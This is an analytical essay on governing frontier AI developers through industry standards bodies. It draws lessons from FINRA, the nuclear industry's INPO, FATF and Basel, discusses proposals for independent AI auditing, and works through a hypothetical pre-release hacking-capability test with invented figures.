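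These figures don't show that brokers behave better than they would without FINRA, because there is no similar group of brokers outside it. Research on individual advisers gives some reason for doubt. The economists Egan, Matvos and Seru found in FINRA's own records that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Many who lost their jobs over misconduct soon found new ones in the industry. FINRA and its predecessor also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, although the SEC missed it too.

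FINRA's enforcement has been falling. *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 percent from 552 in 2024. FINRA's own count for 2024 was 730, so the two must use different definitions. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or a more lenient regulator, and the count alone doesn't show which.

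An organisation funded by its members' fees also has some reason to be lenient with them. After a surplus in 2024, FINRA's board approved a $50 million rebate to member firms (FINRA, 2025). FINRA expected the rebate to have no effect on its regulatory work, and that may well be right, but members who get back what their regulator doesn't spend will rarely ask it to spend more. An AI standards body funded by developers would be in the same position.

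FINRA's strongest penalty, expulsion, depends on government backing. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the case. The court thought a private body probably could not lawfully put a company out of business on its own. A purely private AI authority would avoid this constitutional problem, but only because it would have no power to exclude anyone from the market.

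### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at any company's reactor could destroy the whole industry.

INPO sends teams to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to deceive. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Chief executives have learned one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant puts at risk.

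Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires INPO membership and has considered the ratings when setting premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator may also have to pay more than $100 million per reactor towards compensation for a major accident at another operator's plant.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. The commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987, after operators were found sleeping in the control room. INPO had warned the plant's owner for years, with little effect. After the shutdown, it sent the owner's board a scathing report, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and losing money.

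American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year to less than one, and plants that had run at about 60 percent of capacity reached about 90 percent by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and changes in the electricity market rewarded plants that ran without interruption.

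The system has missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the regulator caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

Critics also object to INPO's secrecy. Its plant reports are confidential, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold reports that INPO had shared with it. INPO's defenders reply that staff would admit fewer mistakes to inspectors if the reports were public. They may be right, but confidentiality means people who live near a plant have to trust a rating they cannot see.

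### What AI developers have in common with them

| Condition | Brokers | Nuclear operators | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay outside? | Generally no, if it deals with the public | In theory, but all operators belong | Yes |
| Is there a regulator behind the body? | Yes | Yes | Not a dedicated one in the United States; the EU enforces its AI Act |
| Do members compete? | Strongly | Little when INPO began, since most served their own regions | Strongly |
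| Would one company's accident hurt the rest? | Sometimes | Badly | Perhaps |
| Do experts agree on good practice? | Mostly | Mostly | Not on how to test for dangerous abilities |

Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, and their chief executives know each other, so peer pressure could have some effect on them. But an engineer from OpenAI could learn a great deal of competitive value from two weeks inside Anthropic, whereas an engineer visiting another power company's plant would learn little that would help win customers. AI developers would therefore probably need independent inspectors instead of peers.

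Shared danger has also been a weaker motive in AI so far. After an accident at one company, the public might turn against all AI developers, or customers might move to a competitor. In the second case, a developer has much less reason to care how its rivals behave.

FINRA is the closer match for an industry of fierce competitors, but the comparison holds only if membership is compulsory and an agency has the legal power to review the body's decisions. Responsible Care had neither, and adding outside auditors made no measurable difference to average emissions. An AI body that copied FINRA's board and rulebook without those two features would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

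### Private standards or enforceable ones

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for leaving AI governance mainly to private standards that companies, researchers and civil society write together by consensus. They compare these standards with the regulation that governments actually produce, rather than claiming that they are ideal, because the goals of an ideal regulator conflict. Such a regulator would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to run, but the procedures that make a regulator accountable also slow it down.

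Mueller and Yoo think private standards do better on that comparison because the people who write the standards know the technology and can revise them quickly. Companies can also try competing standards and learn which work, and a standard can apply across borders without a treaty. Mueller and Yoo concede that nobody has to follow these standards and that industry may capture the process, but they think careful design and government support can keep both problems manageable.

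Mueller and Yoo are right to insist on a realistic comparison. The EU wrote its AI law first and then waited years for the standards that companies need to follow it. But Mueller and Yoo draw heavily on the success of standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. Many of those are compatibility standards, which are largely self-enforcing, so their success is weak evidence that companies would follow a standard that makes them delay a profitable model.

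Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) takes the opposing view. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings wants governments to accept the offer with two changes. Civil society and governments should take part alongside companies, and the standards should be enforceable, because voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion". Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition, such as smaller companies' access to computing power, which would give members considerably more to disagree about.

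Two precedents come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. FATF reviews how well countries apply them and publishes a blacklist, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with the countries on it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that dates from 1974, wrote the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. National regulators enforce these rules.

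Both bodies are encouraging examples of how formally voluntary standards can become binding in practice. But their members are mainly governments and public authorities, which already had power over their own banks, and companies do not acquire that power by forming a standards body. Even governments can delay putting standards into effect, as the United States and the EU did with parts of the final Basel III package agreed in 2017. A blacklist also works best against countries that need access to the main financial centres.

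The two positions can be combined because Mueller and Yoo mainly discuss who should write the standards, while Brookings is more concerned with who makes companies follow them. A private body could write a test and a government could require companies to pass it, which is roughly how FINRA works and how Hassabis's plan would eventually work.

### Auditors, buyers, insurers and courts

Each of these plans needs someone to find out what a developer has done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent auditors with access to staff and to confidential information, including a model's internal workings and training records. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm there before the company releases it.

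Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first for all frontier developers now and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The first level matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors deeper access and makes them less reliant on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

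Auditors can be captured as easily as tiebreakers if the company being audited chooses and pays them. The proposal includes standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and developers, and research into other ways of paying auditors. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect accounting firms after the Enron scandal. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

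Audits find violations but do not penalise them, so the more important question is who acts on the result.

**Buyers.** Governments could require an audit before they buy an AI system, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, with stricter requirements for health and defence. This would affect even companies that never joined the standards body, but it would put little pressure on a company that sells little to the government.

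An insurer can charge more to cover an unaudited model or refuse to cover it. Insurers have been asking to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. If nobody knows whether a policy covers AI, a company gains little by making its models safer to insure. Insurers also have few past accidents on which to base prices.

**Courts.** A published standard can affect even a company that rejected it, because people harmed by the company's model can point out in court that it skipped a test its competitors ran. Following an industry's usual practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none. But lawsuits come after the harm, and it can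 be very hard to prove that a particular model caused it.

A standards body can also offer rewards. Simcoe describes how the makers of HDMI, the video connector, charge manufacturers 5 cents per product instead of 15 if they display the HDMI logo. An AI body could similarly give members cheaper audits or early warning of security flaws, although withholding urgent safety information to punish outsiders would defeat the body's purpose.

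### A pre-release test, step by step

Suppose five developers, A to E, discuss a standard for testing whether a new model can hack into computer networks. A, B, C and D set up a body to write the standard, but E refuses to join because it thinks testing would slow it down. All figures in this example are invented.

**Drafting.** The four members sign a charter before anybody proposes a test. The charter gives independent members a majority on the board and names a pool of experts who will settle any dispute that lasts more than six months. Outsiders, including E and developers of open models, can comment on drafts, and the drafters must answer every substantial objection. Simcoe notes that the American National Standards Institute requires similar openness, balance and rights of appeal before it accredits a standards body. These features would also help the AI body defend against an antitrust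 claim.

The members quickly agree on a form for reporting incidents and on what auditors may see. They publish both at once and set a date for the test.

Members A and B want an automated benchmark that takes three days. Members C and D want experts to spend three weeks trying to break into a copy of a company's network with the model's help. Each side has two votes, so they are deadlocked. The charter requires members to run both tests until the dispute is settled, so nobody saves money by stalling.

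**Decision.** After six months, the body draws five experts at random from the pool. None has worked for or held shares in any of the five developers in the past two years. They compare the two proposals and any compromises members have suggested, two at a time. They choose a compromise in which every model takes the benchmark and only those above a certain score go on to the three-week trial. They publish their reasons and set a review for the following year. A and B are unhappy, but they accepted the procedure before they knew how it would affect them.

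**Audit.** The body assigns an auditor to each developer and pays the auditor from a common fund. The resulting certificate covers one version of a model and lapses when the developer changes the model substantially.

B breaches the body's rules by upgrading its model and releasing it without repeating the trial. Releasing three weeks early is worth $40 million to B. If auditors catch half of such breaches, the penalty has to exceed $80 million to deter them. The body can publish its finding and suspend the certificate, but the size of the penalty depends on how much B's customers and insurer value the certificate.

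| Annual value of a certificate | To B | To E |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to government agencies that require one | $60 million | $20 million |
| Lower insurance premiums | $30 million | $10 million |
| Total | $90 million | $30 million |
| Amount needed to change the company's decision | More than $80 million | More than $50 million |

If B expects to lose the certificate for a year, the $90 million loss is just enough to deter it. If auditors caught only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to exceed $160 million to deter it, so B would do better to cheat. A joint boycott of B would be legally risky, so each agency and insurer has to decide for itself.

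**Appeal.** B argues that its upgrade was too small to need a new trial. A panel of three people who took no part in the earlier decisions hears the case. They can correct factual errors and check that the body followed its rules, but they cannot reopen the choice of test. Hardie's methods have a similar limit, since a group that agrees to use one is treated as agreeing to its result. The panel finds that the upgraded model scores far higher on hacking tasks and upholds the suspension. It also agrees with B that the definition of a substantial change is vague, and sends the definition back to the drafters.

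Joining the body would cost developer E $50 million a year in tests and delays, and a certificate would bring it only $30 million. E stays out, so the panel, the auditors and the appeal have no effect on it. If E's lawyers thought that skipping the test would add $25 million a year to its expected legal damages, joining would be worth $55 million and E would join. Otherwise only a legal requirement would bring E in, as it does for stockbrokers. A regulator could make passing the body's test a condition for selling a model, so that developers who took the test would no longer compete with one that avoided it.

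### Developers abroad, open models and changing science

A national requirement covers only what a foreign developer sells in that country. Several governments could require the same certificate, much as banking regulators apply the Basel rules, but they would need to include the countries where the developers are based. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a group built around the United States and China as medium for both speed and legitimacy, and suggests that the group start with basic matters such as incident response plans. Agreement on those would be useful, but it would be a much smaller commitment than letting a foreign inspector examine an unreleased model.

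The design also works poorly for open models, because suspending a certificate has no effect on people who have already downloaded a copy. They can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the test before release would have to cover what a skilled user could turn the model into. That is much harder to measure than what the model does at release. A developer that gives its model away may also have few sales or insurance savings to lose from a suspension.

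The panel can choose between two tests of hacking ability, but both may be poor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system, and they want findings to expire automatically when that happens. In the example, certificates expire this way, but the test stays in place for a year. A shorter review period would let the body replace a bad test sooner, though A and B, having just lost the dispute, could then reopen it every few months.
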